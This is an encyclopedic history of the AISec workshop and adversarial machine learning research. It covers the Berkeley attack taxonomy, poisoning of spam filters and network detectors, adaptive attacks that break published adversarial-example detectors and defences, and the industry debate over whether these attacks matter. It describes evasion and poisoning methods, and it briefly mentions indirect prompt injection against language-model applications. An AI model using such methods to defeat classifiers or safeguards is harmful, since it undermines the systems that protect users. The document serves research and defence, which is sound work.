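# AISec's influence on adversarial robustness research and AI safety

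## AISec's origins and its taxonomy of attacks, 2006–2014

AISec, the ACM Workshop on Artificial Intelligence and Security, is a yearly academic meeting about using machine learning to protect computers and about protecting machine learning from attack. It runs alongside the ACM Conference on Computer and Communications Security (CCS), one of the four leading conferences in computer security. The first AISec, in 2008, received 20 submissions, from which the organisers accepted seven research papers and two position papers. The 19th took place in The Hague on 15 November 2026, with 39 papers on its programme. Papers must be new, and the ACM publishes them as proceedings. Besides original research, the workshop accepts position papers, surveys that systematise earlier work and, since 2026, benchmarks. Its topics range from spam and malware detection to AI safety.

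Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on learning systems and of learning systems that can resist them. A spam filter, for example, can learn which words suggest spam from mail that people have already sorted. In an evasion attack, a spammer rewrites a message until the trained filter lets it through, by misspelling telltale words or adding words common in ordinary mail. In a poisoning attack, the spammer sends mail that will end up in the training data, so that the filter learns to misclassify messages. Researchers begin from a threat model, a description of what the attacker wants, knows and can do. An "adversarial example" is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a model gets it wrong. "Adversarial robustness" is how well a model keeps behaving correctly when someone chooses its inputs to make it fail.

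AISec's influence on this field is easy to overstate because the people who organise the workshop and publish there also publish at larger venues. An idea counts as the workshop's only if it first appeared there. Work that the same people published elsewhere is evidence of their influence, but only weak evidence of the workshop's. Researchers who started from different problems developed other ideas independently. The early workshop's best-known product, a taxonomy of attacks on learning systems, contains ideas of each kind.

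### A taxonomy older than its AISec version

The core of the taxonomy predates AISec by two years. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006), all at the University of California, Berkeley, presented it in *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* at ASIACCS, a security symposium. Their running example was an intrusion detection system, which watches a network and labels each event as normal or as an intrusion. They sorted attacks on such a system by whether the attacker influences its training, whether the attack lets intrusions through or makes the system useless, and how narrowly the attacker aims.

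They also calculated how many attack points poisoning requires in one simple case. The detector accepts as normal every point within a fixed distance *R* of the average of its training data, and it retrains on the points it has accepted. An attacker who wants it to accept a forbidden point keeps adding points at the edge of the accepted region, on the side nearest the target, and each retraining moves the centre toward the target. If the detector starts with *N* legitimate points and never discards data, moving the centre by *D* times *R* takes at least *N*(e^*D* − 1) attack points. With 1,000 legitimate points, a shift of three radii takes about 19,000. This exponential growth helps the defender, but a detector that never discards data also adapts more and more slowly to legitimate changes in traffic.

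At the first AISec, the Berkeley group proposed a research agenda in *Open problems in the security of learning* (Barreno, Bartlett and colleagues, 2008). The agenda was to find bounds on what an attacker can do to a learning system, work out how much an attack's success depends on the attacker's information and influence, and develop techniques for secure learning. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010), a journal article, gave the fullest statement of the taxonomy, used it to classify the published attacks, and recast the problem as a game between attacker and defender.

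### What the 2011 paper added

J. D. Tygar, one of the group, gave an invited talk on the work at AISec 2010. Huang, Joseph and colleagues, including Tygar, expanded it into a sixteen-page paper, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, for the 2011 workshop. They credit the taxonomy to the 2006 paper. They also credit Pavel Laskov and Marius Kloft, who published a four-page paper at AISec 2009, with extending the taxonomy into a framework for measuring threats quantitatively.

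The taxonomy has three axes. *Influence* separates causative attacks, which alter the training process through the training data, from exploratory attacks, which probe or deceive the trained system without affecting its training. These are now usually called "poisoning" and "evasion", although "exploratory" also covers probing a system for information. *Security violation* describes the harm. In an integrity attack, hostile material passes as harmless. In an availability attack, the system makes so many errors, usually by blocking legitimate material, that it becomes unusable. In a privacy attack, the attacker extracts confidential information from the learner. *Specificity* ranges from targeted attacks, which focus on one item or a small set, to indiscriminate attacks, which seek any error within a broad class.

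Privacy is the clearest addition. In 2006 Barreno and colleagues had remarked that a classifier's decision boundary, the line it draws between the classes, might reveal confidential facts about its training data, but they gave the danger no place in the classification. Huang and colleagues made it a category and tied it to differential privacy, a guarantee that the computer scientist Cynthia Dwork had formulated in 2006. A randomised procedure *M* is ε-differentially private if, for every two databases *D*₁ and *D*₂ that differ in a single row and for every possible output *t*,

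log ( Pr[*M*(*D*₁) = *t*] / Pr[*M*(*D*₂) = *t*] ) ≤ ε.

When ε is small, the output hardly depends on any one row. Even an attacker who knows every other row and has unlimited computing power will probably fail to identify the missing one from a limited number of queries. The mathematics did not come from AISec; the paper's contribution was to classify leaks of training data under the same scheme as spam that evades a filter.

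In this game, the defender first chooses a learning algorithm *H*. The attacker, who may know *H*, then chooses one procedure for corrupting the training data and another for corrupting the evaluation data. The algorithm learns a classifier *f* from the corrupted training data, and the evaluation compares the labels *f* gives to the corrupted evaluation data with the true ones. In an exploratory attack, the attacker corrupts only the evaluation data. Because the attacker moves after the defender, a defence has to withstand someone who has had the chance to study it. Barreno and colleagues had already published this structure in 2010, in a more detailed form that assigned a penalty to each kind of error.

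The AISec paper is more original on what an attacker can do, where it names two models. Under the insertion model, the attacker has complete control over a small number of data points. A spammer, for example, can write anything but can send only a limited number of messages. Under the alteration model, the attacker can change any or all of the data, but only to a limited degree. Insertion attacks therefore need to be measured by the number of points the attacker needs, and alteration attacks by the size of the change. The 2010 article had mentioned the same range of powers in passing but had not turned it into models.

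The paper distinguishes between an attacker's knowledge of the learning algorithm, of the features (the properties of the data that the algorithm looks at) and of the data themselves. Huang and colleagues start from Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from nineteenth-century cryptography that a system's security should not depend on unrealistic hopes of secrecy. Designers should therefore assume that the attacker knows the algorithm. Keeping the features secret may help somewhat, though an attacker can often approximate them. Secrecy is most plausible for the training data, which organisations often protect for other reasons. Huang and colleagues also warn that it may be "overly pessimistic" to assume an attacker who knows all three components, since such an attacker can rebuild the classifier exactly and design the best possible attack on it. In the 2010 journal article, the group had preferred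 to overestimate attackers when in doubt.

### Two attacks placed on the axes

The paper's main examples are poisoning attacks that members of the group had published elsewhere, in 2008 and 2009. The first targeted SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter. SpamBayes scores each word by how often it has appeared in spam and in legitimate mail, then combines the scores of the words in a message to label it spam, legitimate or unsure. In a dictionary attack, the spammer sends messages containing a very large number of different words. The user marks them as spam, the filter retrains, and thousands of harmless words now count as evidence of spam. The attack mainly affects the scores of rare words, because common words have already appeared in plenty of legitimate mail. Any particular rare word is unlikely to turn up again, but most messages contain a few rare words.

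Barreno and colleagues report results for a spam filter trained on inboxes of about 1,000 messages, of which the attacker controlled 1%. Without an attack, the filter correctly recognised 97% of legitimate mail. That fell to 66% after an attack using the contents of a spelling dictionary, 47% with a word list from Usenet discussion groups that included slang and common misspellings, and 4.6% with a theoretical attack using every possible word. In the taxonomy, these are causative, indiscriminate availability attacks, and the spammer gains if the frustrated user turns the filter off.

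A focused attack targets one particular email, such as a competitor's bid or order, that the attacker wants to keep from the recipient. The attacker fills the attack messages with words the target email probably contains. When the attacker guessed half of the target's words correctly, the filter classified only 5.8% of target emails as legitimate, but it marked most as "unsure" and only 23% as spam. When the attacker guessed every word, the filter marked 86% as spam and none as legitimate.

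The group tested a defence called Reject On Negative Impact against both attacks. It trains the filter with and without each new message and discards any message that makes the filter noticeably less accurate on a set of test emails. It caught every dictionary message but only between 7% and 25% of the focused attack messages, depending on how much the attacker had guessed, because damage to a single future email barely shows in a test on other emails. Testing only the indiscriminate dictionary attack would therefore have suggested that the defence solved the problem. The method also made training about a hundred times slower.

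The second system attacked was an anomaly detector for Abilene, an American research network. It measured traffic on 54 links and used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the few directions in which data vary most. The detector treated variation along those directions as normal and raised an alarm at large departures from them. An attacker who planned to flood a route could first send irregular junk traffic, or "chaff", along it during the training period. The detector then treated more variation on that route as normal, so the later flood stood out less. This is a causative integrity attack targeted at one route. It belongs to the alteration model because the attacker can add traffic in a given period but does not control the rest.

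Huang and colleagues report that chaff amounting to an average 10% increase in link traffic raised the share of floods that evaded the detector from 3.67% to 28%. The attacker could see only the traffic on the link where the chaff entered. A more patient attacker could spread the poisoning over several weekly retrainings, starting with a little chaff and adding more each week. When the chaff grew by 5% or 15% a week, the detector missed markedly more floods within a few weeks, while growth of 1% or 2% took many weeks but was harder to notice. The group's remedy was a version of the detector's statistical method that was less sensitive to extreme values.

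In both examples, Huang and colleagues judged which attacks were worth studying. They left out integrity attacks on SpamBayes that required spam labelled "legitimate" in the training data, because the filter's own users label the mail and are hard to trick into marking spam as legitimate. Tricking them into marking a garbled message as spam is much easier, so the group attacked availability instead. They added that this argument fails for web-based mail services, where many users may themselves be malicious. For the network detector, they tested an attacker who could see all present and future traffic, but they called such knowledge impossible to obtain and used the case only to find the limits of the method. They were also cautious about theoretical results on evasion. An algorithm may need a number of queries that seems modest in theory, but a spammer facing a filter with hundreds of thousands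 of word features cannot send that many test messages, and has to send real emails rather than abstract lists of features. The critics' later charge that academics across the field study unrealistic attackers therefore does not fit this paper well.

### From Berkeley to NIST

Biggio and Roli based the taxonomy in *Wild Patterns*, their 2018 history of the field, on the Berkeley scheme. They kept the three violations and the two kinds of influence, and further divided the attacker's aims by "error specificity", meaning whether the attacker wants an input to receive one particular wrong label or any wrong label. This distinction is useful for systems that recognise many kinds of object, whereas a spam filter has essentially one wrong answer to give. They also classified attackers by whether they had full, partial or almost no knowledge of the system, a division that became important in testing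 defences.

The scheme reached the US government when the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019). The draft cites the AISec paper as its first reference, for the definition of the field, and words its own definition similarly. Huang and colleagues had defined adversarial machine learning as "the design of machine learning algorithms that can resist these sophisticated attacks", together with the study of attackers' capabilities and limitations. The draft defines it as "the design of ML algorithms that can resist security challenges", together with the study of attackers' capabilities and the consequences of attacks.

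The AISec paper matters much less elsewhere in the NIST draft. It is the only AISec paper among the 30 references, and it is listed as an additional source, while the primary sources were five surveys from 2018. Three of the glossary's 104 entries, including "causative attack", cite the 2006 paper, but no entry cites the AISec paper. Tabassi and colleagues caution that their references are not meant to identify who originated a term, so the count shows only which texts they worked from. The draft's defences also include Reject On Negative Impact, which was likewise Berkeley work first published outside AISec.

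By then, the word "targeted" had changed its meaning. The Berkeley group had used it for an attack on a particular item, such as a single email. In the NIST draft, "targeted misclassification" means forcing inputs into a particular wrong class, such as getting any image classified as a speed-limit sign. Biggio and Roli had objected to this usage in the deep-learning literature and declined to adopt it.

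NIST withdrew the draft in March 2023 in favour of a new document, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, whose current edition dates from March 2025 (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of the system's life cycle at which the attack happens, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The stage of attack corresponds to the older influence axis. Specificity is no longer an axis and is now only a label on certain kinds of poisoning. Availability, integrity and privacy remain top-level headings, alongside new ones for supply-chain attacks and, for generative systems, misuse. The three older headings now also cover attacks that researchers were not considering in 2011. Indirect prompt injection, in which a third party plants instructions in material that a language-model application reads, appears under all three.

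The categories alone are weak evidence of AISec's influence. Confidentiality, integrity and availability were standard goals of computer security long before anyone applied them to machine learning, and a government standards body might well have adopted them without AISec. The definition in the 2019 draft is better evidence, because its wording and citation both point to the AISec paper. The 2025 edition still refers to designing algorithms and systems that can withstand attack, but there Vassilev and colleagues cite NIST's own risk-management framework.

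### Rediscovery after 2014

Most people who work on adversarial examples today came to them through deep learning, a line of research that began separately. In 2014 Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes to an image too small for a person to see could make a deep neural network misclassify it. According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy's group was trying to understand what networks learn, not to study security, and looked for the smallest change that would alter a network's answer. The group expected to see the object's shape or background change, but found almost no visible difference. Biggio's group had published a similar attack at a machine-learning conference a year earlier, after asking how malware might escape detection. Both groups used the model's gradient, which shows how to change an input to shift the output fastest. Biggio and Roli call the two discoveries independent.

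Biggio and Roli argue that researchers who dated the field from 2014 went on to rediscover things the security community already knew, including attacks built on a substitute model, which the attacker trains to imitate the real one, and attacks that improve an input over many small steps. They are interested parties, since much of the overlooked work is theirs and Biggio was also an AISec author. But even if they are entirely right, their account is evidence against AISec's influence. Their timeline of evasion research from 2004 to 2018 gives the venue for nearly every item, and AISec is not among them. The early results that deep-learning researchers missed had mostly appeared at general machine-learning and data-mining conferences, where they were easier to find than at a workshop.

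The two communities also searched for different adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest change that turns an input *x* into an input *x*′ with a different label. This is a good way to find out how unstable a model is, but an attacker has no reason to make only the smallest change. Biggio and Roli preferred to fix a maximum distance, *d*(*x*, *x*′) ≤ *d*max, and search within it for the input that the model misclassifies with the greatest confidence, then repeat the search with larger maximum distances. Several defences that had appeared to work against minimal changes failed once researchers attacked them with high-confidence examples.

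## Testing defences against attackers who know them, 2014–2020

After 2014, researchers proposed many defences to protect image classifiers from adversarial examples, and others soon broke most of them. The designers often tested their defences only against weak attacks. A common choice was the fast gradient sign method, which computes the model's gradient once and moves every pixel one small step in the direction that increases the error. Its inventors wanted to show that neural networks behave almost linearly, not to find the best adversarial examples. A defence could stop nearly all of these attacks and still fail against one that took many smaller steps.

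By 2017, some researchers had turned from classifying adversarial examples correctly to detecting and rejecting them. Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten such detectors from seven papers in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, an AISec paper. They designed an attack for each detector that took account of how it worked, which researchers now call an adaptive attack.

### Ten detectors and three attackers

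Carlini and Wagner tested the detectors against three attackers. The unaware attacker does not know that a detector exists and tries only to fool the classifier. The fully informed, or "white-box", attacker knows the classifier, the detector and all their parameters. The partly informed attacker knows what kind of detector it is and how the defender trained it, but has neither its parameters nor the exact training data. This attacker trains a substitute model on similar data, creates images that fool it, and hopes that they also fool the original.

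They used two standard image sets. MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 small colour photographs of ten kinds of object, such as trucks and aeroplanes. Without any attack, their networks classified 99.4% of the digits and 91.5% of the photographs correctly.

Given an original image *x* and a wrong label *t* chosen by the attacker, the basic attack looks for a changed image *x*′ that minimises

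‖*x*′ − *x*‖₂² + *c* · ℓ(*x*′),

where

ℓ(*x*′) = max( max{*Z*(*x*′)ᵢ : *i* ≠ *t*} − *Z*(*x*′)ₜ , −κ ).

The first term is the distortion, measured as the squared Euclidean distance between the two images. The second term, ℓ, measures how far the attack is from success. *Z*(*x*′)ᵢ is the network's raw score for label *i*, before it converts scores into probabilities. The inner maximum is the highest score among the labels other than *t*, so the difference is positive while another label leads and negative once *t* does. The constant κ sets how big a lead the attacker wants. Once *t* leads by κ, ℓ stops falling and the attack only reduces the distortion. The constant *c* balances the two aims. The image barely changes and keeps its label if *c* is too small, and changes more than it needs to if *c* is too large. The attack finds a suitable *c* by trying different values, and for each one it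 improves the image in many small steps using the gradient.

Using raw scores matters because probabilities can vary by several orders of magnitude during the search, in which case no single value of *c* balances the two terms.

One detector, by Kathrin Grosse and colleagues, added an extra label to the classifier. They trained an ordinary network, generated adversarial examples against it, and then trained a new network to give those examples the extra label. On MNIST, the detector caught 98.5% of the examples that Carlini and Wagner made as attackers unaware of the defence. When they used their knowledge of the defence to run the same attack directly on the new network, it succeeded every time. The mean distortion rose only from 2.05 to 2.26, whereas people begin to notice the changes at about 3.8. To test an attacker with partial knowledge, Carlini and Wagner split the training data in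 half, trained one network on each half, and used the first to attack the second. The attack succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as without the defence, and needed only 4% more distortion.

### A better attack on the dropout detector

Reuben Feinman and colleagues had proposed a detector based on dropout, a technique that switches off randomly chosen parts of a network. The detector runs the network on the same image many times, with different parts switched off, and rejects the image if the answers vary too much. It was one of the stronger defences, catching 75% of adversarial examples on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 when the attacker was unaware of it.

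Carlini and Wagner first tried an adaptive attack that had worked on other detectors. They combined the classifier and the detector into a single function, with "adversarial" as an additional label, and attacked that function. The detector still caught 60% of the examples, but this was due to a problem with the attack. The detector calculates its measure of disagreement from probabilities, so no value of the attack's constant *c* worked well. A designer who had stopped after this attack could have wrongly reported that the defence withstood an informed attacker.

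Carlini and Wagner then changed the objective to add up ℓ over several copies of the network, each with a different fixed set of parts switched off. An image that gets label *t* from every copy will probably get it from the randomised network too, so the answers will not vary. This attack succeeded 98% of the time, but the defence did increase the mean distortion. It rose to 3.68 on MNIST, close to what people can see, and about fivefold on CIFAR-10, where the changes remained invisible. They considered this defence the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken, and thought randomisation the most promising direction for future work.

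Another detector, by Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel, used principal component analysis, the statistical method that the Berkeley group had attacked in a network detector. It looked for unusual activity in the directions along which normal images hardly vary, and on MNIST, adversarial examples stood out clearly. Carlini and Wagner found that these directions corresponded mostly to pixels at the edge of the image. Each MNIST digit is centred on a larger blank square, so the border pixels of a real image are almost always zero, while typical attacks change them slightly. The detector was in effect checking whether the border was blank, and an attacker could evade it by leaving the border unchanged. On CIFAR-10, the detector found no difference between real and adversarial images.

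### The tally and the recommendations

Six of the ten detectors performed much worse even against the unaware attacker than their designers had believed, because Carlini and Wagner used a stronger attack. All ten failed against the fully informed attacker. Five added no robustness, three added a little, and two helped only on simple images. On CIFAR-10, an attacker could defeat all ten with changes too small to see.

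The comparison had two weaknesses. Carlini and Wagner could not get the code for seven detectors, even on request, so they rebuilt them from the published descriptions. They also tested one detector designed for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, only on the two smaller datasets, arguing that ImageNet classifiers are even easier to attack. Neither weakness casts much doubt on the overall result, since the attacks succeeded so widely with ordinary methods.

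Carlini and Wagner made five recommendations, which they admitted might look obvious, though most of the papers they examined had not followed any of them:

- Test a defence with the strongest known attacks, not only with quick ones such as the fast gradient sign method.
- Show that white-box attacks fail, using an objective that rewards fooling the classifier and the detector together.
- Report both the true positive rate (the share of attacks caught) and the false positive rate (the share of normal images rejected). A detector with 60% accuracy might be very useful if it never rejects a normal image, and useless if it rejects many.
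- Test on more than MNIST.
- Release the source code.

### Defences that hide the gradient

The next large test covered defences designed to classify adversarial examples correctly. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine that ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, had accepted that year. All nine were said to withstand white-box attacks, though none came with a mathematical guarantee. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients, which are useless to an attacker even though the adversarial examples still exist. Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven completely and one partly.

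Thermometer encoding replaces the brightness of each pixel with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 on a ten-step scale becomes 1111110000. The encoded value changes in jumps, which have no useful gradient. Athalye and colleagues ran the defended network normally but replaced the jumps with a smooth approximation when calculating the gradient. The encoding's designers had reported 80% accuracy under attack when they combined it with adversarial training, which means training a network on adversarial examples with their correct labels. The new attack reduced this to 30%. Adversarial training alone reached 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust.

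Another defence resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had dismissed an attack covering many of the possible choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over a sample of those choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients both used adversarial training. In the stronger version, by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, training chooses the network's parameters θ to minimise the average of

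max over δ of loss(*x* + δ, *y*; θ),

where *y* is the correct label of image *x* and δ is any change within the permitted size. The attack is thus part of training: at each step, the designers search for the worst change they can find and teach the network to resist it. Athalye and colleagues could not disprove the robustness that Mądry's group had claimed.

An attacker can also do without the gradient altogether, as another paper at AISec 2017 had shown. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, attacked "black-box" models, to which the attacker can only send images and see the confidence scores that come back. Their method makes one pixel value slightly larger, then slightly smaller, and compares the results:

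gradient for pixel value *i* ≈ ( *f*(*x* + *h*e*ᵢ*) − *f*(*x* − *h*e*ᵢ*) ) / 2*h*,

where *f* is the attacker's objective, e*ᵢ* selects pixel value *i*, and *h* is 0.0001. For Inception-v3, a large image classifier, a full gradient would take 536,406 queries, so ZOO updates 128 values at a time. When Chen and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance on CIFAR-10, ZOO succeeded in 96.8% of cases, with almost the same distortion as Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which always succeeded. Attacks by way of a substitute model succeeded in at most 11.5%. On Inception-v3, ZOO produced some wrong label for 88.9% of images, but each attack took up to 192,000 gradient estimates, at two queries apiece. That is acceptable for testing one's own model, but a real attacker might find it hard to send so many queries unnoticed.

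### Adaptive attacks become normal, and insufficient

Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) turned this experience into a guide, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*. They asked designers to state a threat model, assume that the attacker knows the defence, and try as hard as possible to break it themselves. Much of their checklist helps designers find out whether an attack failed because of a mistake. If doubling the number of steps makes an attack more successful, the original attack had not finished. An attacker who may change every pixel by half its range can turn any picture solid grey, so if a model still seems accurate at that distortion, the test is probably faulty. They also recommend ZOO, a black-box attack, because if it beats a white-box attack, that suggests the defence is hiding its gradient.

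Carlini and colleagues warned that their checklist was "neither necessary nor sufficient" and that following it blindly would probably do harm. The 2018 study had included a similar list of five warning signs of obfuscated gradients, with a similar caution. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had nevertheless begun treating the absence of those signs as proof of real robustness. Some defences hide their gradients without showing all the signs.

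*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) estimates that the designers of nearly all new defences were trying adaptive attacks by 2020, compared with a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. The 2017 figure comes from the AISec study. Tramèr and colleagues also examined thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences and broke them all, reducing accuracy under attack to well below what the designers had reported. They needed no new techniques. The designers had usually either reused an attack that had broken an earlier defence or given their attack a poor objective.

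One of the thirteen defences had looked sound even to Tramèr and colleagues. It had a separate detector for each class and accepted an image only if the detector for the predicted class accepted it. The designers' own adaptive attack first fooled the classifier and then tried to fool the detectors for all the wrong classes at once. An attacker needs to fool only one of those detectors, so the attack wasted most of the permitted distortion. Tramèr and colleagues took each wrong class in turn and targeted only its detector. Accuracy under attack fell from 30% to 11%.

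Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no automated tool could replace an attack designed by hand. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein had just released an automated tool, AutoAttack, which runs several different attacks on a model without any tuning. It had been tried on four of the same thirteen defences and only partly succeeded against two that Tramèr and colleagues broke completely. It also cannot be applied directly to detectors. But comparing hundreds of models requires a standard test, and AutoAttack became the basis of the main public ranking, *RobustBench* (2020). *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses* (2021) narrowed the gap between the two approaches with a program that searches for an attack suited to each defence. For ten of 24 defences, the program found 3.0% to 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and it did about as well or better on the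 rest. Some adaptation can therefore be automated, and a good AutoAttack score can still overstate a model's robustness.

Robustness to small image changes remains unsolved in 2026. According to *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026), adversarial training still holds up under adaptive attack, but it works poorly for large models, protects mainly against the kind of change used in training, and makes models less accurate on ordinary images. Some newer defences come with a mathematical guarantee, but they take a lot of computation to run, and the guarantee typically covers only the smallest of the changes that people fail to notice. *VanillaBench* (2026), which compares the models on RobustBench with ordinary ones, finds that the loss of accuracy has shrunk but is still substantial, especially on harder datasets.

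### How much began at AISec

The principle behind adaptive testing is much older than the 2017 study. The 2019 guide bases it on Kerckhoffs' principle, as Huang and colleagues had done at AISec in 2011. Biggio's group had already defined levels of attacker knowledge. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, a 2013 conference paper that Biggio, Corona and colleagues posted online in 2017, tested classifiers, including detectors of malicious PDF files, against attackers with perfect and with limited knowledge. The attacker with limited knowledge used a substitute classifier, much as Carlini and Wagner's partly informed attacker did.

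Carlini and Wagner credited all three of their attackers to that paper, but Biggio and colleagues did not include an attacker unaware of the defence. Carlini and Wagner added this attacker only to show that some detectors failed even against someone who knew nothing about them. In the 2019 guide, Carlini and his co-authors wrote that the pair regretted not making this explicit, and they discouraged researchers from citing Carlini and Wagner's study to justify testing against an unaware attacker.

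Carlini and Wagner had already presented the main attack at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a leading security conference, and used it to break defensive distillation, a well-known defence. At AISec, they first published a comparison of many defences under one method, with a new objective where a defence required it, and recommendations based on the results. While Biggio and colleagues had examined how vulnerable ordinary classifiers were, Carlini and Wagner tested ten defences against an attacker who had studied them and showed that none still worked.

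Athalye and colleagues later wrote that much of their advice repeated the AISec study and the work of Mądry's group, and the 2019 guide cites the study for the idea of an adaptive adversary. But Carlini was an author of all four papers from 2017 to 2020, and only the first was an AISec paper, so they show the influence of a small group of researchers more clearly than that of the workshop. Since Carlini and Wagner were already breaking defences elsewhere, the norm would probably have spread without AISec, though perhaps a little later.

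The workshop brought together Biggio, Carlini and Tramèr, who each co-edited its proceedings: Biggio from 2017 to 2019, Carlini in 2019 and 2021, and Tramèr in 2022 and 2023, according to the *Workshop on Security and Artificial Intelligence (AISec)* page of dblp, a computer-science bibliography. Its programme also went beyond evasion. At the 2017 workshop, *Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (Muñoz-González, Wongrassamee et al., 2017) extended poisoning attacks to neural networks. To design a harmful training example, an attacker has to know how it will affect the finished model, and calculating this for a neural network had taken too much computation. The paper made the calculation practical by retracing the training process backwards.

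Nicolas Papernot, then at Google Brain, gave the 2018 keynote. *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (Papernot, 2018) applied Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1970s design principles for computer systems to machine learning. Papernot argued that defences that hide a model's gradient violate the principle of open design, which is essentially Kerckhoffs' principle, and that an adaptive attacker can get round them. Another principle is to compare the effort an attack requires with the attacker's resources. Papernot observed that early work on evasion had done this but most recent work had not, probably because researchers had turned to images, which anyone can alter almost instantly and however they like.

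## The dispute over practical relevance, 2018–2025

While some researchers looked for better ways to test defences, others asked whether the tests had much to do with security. These critics accepted that the attacks worked but doubted that anyone outside a laboratory would carry them out, and therefore that defences against them protected anyone.

### Attackers who need invisible changes

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), most of them at Google Brain, made this case at length in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*. They looked at more than fifty papers on defences and found nearly the same rules in all of them: the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, usually an image, and may change it only by a small mathematical distance. They then looked for a real product or service whose attackers would have to obey such rules and found none. Someone who illegally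 streams a boxing match can crop the video or add a border to get past a copyright detector, because viewers will tolerate the changes. A malware author can rewrite a program in any way that leaves it working, and a thief can hold anything up to a stolen phone's face-recognition camera.

The usual example in the literature was a stop sign altered so subtly that only a self-driving car would misread it. Gilmer and colleagues pointed out that a vandal could knock the sign over, which takes no expertise and works on every car. Signs blow over in the wind too, so the cars have to cope with missing ones anyway.

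They added that an attacker may not need to change an image at all. In what they called the "test set attack", the attacker submits ordinary images until the model gets one wrong. Many defences made models less accurate on ordinary images, which made this attack easier.

Part of the criticism applies to the AISec study of ten detectors, in which Carlini and Wagner let the attacker respond to a fixed detector. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, the defender can collect examples of it and train a detector on them. Gilmer and colleagues noted that Carlini and Wagner had not discussed whether the broken detectors might be useful in that situation, which is closer to the daily contest between spammers and spam filters.

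Ian Goodfellow, a co-author who had helped start the research on small changes, replied that he and his colleagues had intended it as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and had hoped that a solution would carry over to harder problems. He still considered such work useful basic research. But the paper's own experiments count against that hope. The best defence for MNIST digits, by Mądry's group, had survived many attacks within the permitted distance. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background and left the digit legible, its accuracy fell to zero. Drawing a randomly placed line across the image also fooled the model, typically within about six tries, and required no knowledge of how it worked.

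Goodfellow's defence is therefore only partly right. A model that fails on small changes cannot be robust to a wider range of changes that includes them, so the problem has to be solved eventually. But solving it first may not bring the wider goal any closer.

Evtimov, Cui and colleagues (2020) reached a similar view from inside a company. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* describes their attacks on machine-learning systems with millions of users, carried out with full access to the software and models. Many of the weaknesses were in ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and making each model more accurate would not have fixed them. Even attackers who knew everything about a system seldom succeeded on the first attempt, so the paper suggested that systems stop responding after several bad inputs. This would make attacks harder without requiring a more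 robust model.

### What organisations knew and feared

In a talk, *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice*, Anderson (2021), then at Microsoft, contrasted more than 2,300 papers written in six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organisations said they were not equipped to protect their models. He did not name the survey in his abstract, but the figure matches one in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, by his Microsoft colleagues Siva Kumar, Nyström and others (2020).

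That survey covered 28 organisations, most of them based in the United States or Europe. Eighteen had more than 1,000 employees, ten were cybersecurity firms, five worked in healthcare and four were government bodies. None was a startup. The interviewers spoke to a machine-learning developer and someone responsible for security at each organisation. According to the paper's introduction, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools. In the detailed findings, the figure is 22 of 25, because three government bodies did not answer the question satisfactorily. Both figures are almost 90%, but the sample is very small.

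The survey suggests that researchers and companies worried about different things. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten respondents chose poisoning, six chose model theft, two chose adversarial examples, and none chose physical adversarial examples such as altered road signs. "Our top threat vector is spearphishing and malware on the box," one security analyst said. After a red-team exercise in which Microsoft attacked its own systems, Anderson similarly concluded that access controls and permissions still did the most to protect the models. The survey does not show that the research was useless, since only five of the organisations said they had a working knowledge of it, and those without the right tools were looking for guidance.

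### What attackers were doing

Anderson also co-wrote the best-known statement of the criticism, *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese et al., 2022), which is based on three case studies. Four of its six authors were from industry.

The first describes how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to pass four layers, whereas researchers usually imagine a single model that reads a post and either blocks or allows it. The first layer looks for signs of automation, the second for fake or stolen accounts, and the third for unusual behaviour, such as acting too fast. Only the fourth examines the content itself, and the deep-learning models that researchers like to attack are most useful there. A blocked spammer usually cannot tell which layer was responsible. Attacks that need thousands of quick queries are likely to fail at the first layer.

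For the second case study, a security company gave the group access to the records of its commercial phishing detector, which analyses images of web pages. In July 2022 the detector gave uncertain results for 9,174 pages imitating the 40 most commonly targeted sites. Two members of the group went through about 4,600 of them until they found 100 that might be adversarial examples. The attackers used simple tricks. They altered the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20. Some pages left out the logo or the name. Phishers have used such methods against text-recognition software for decades.

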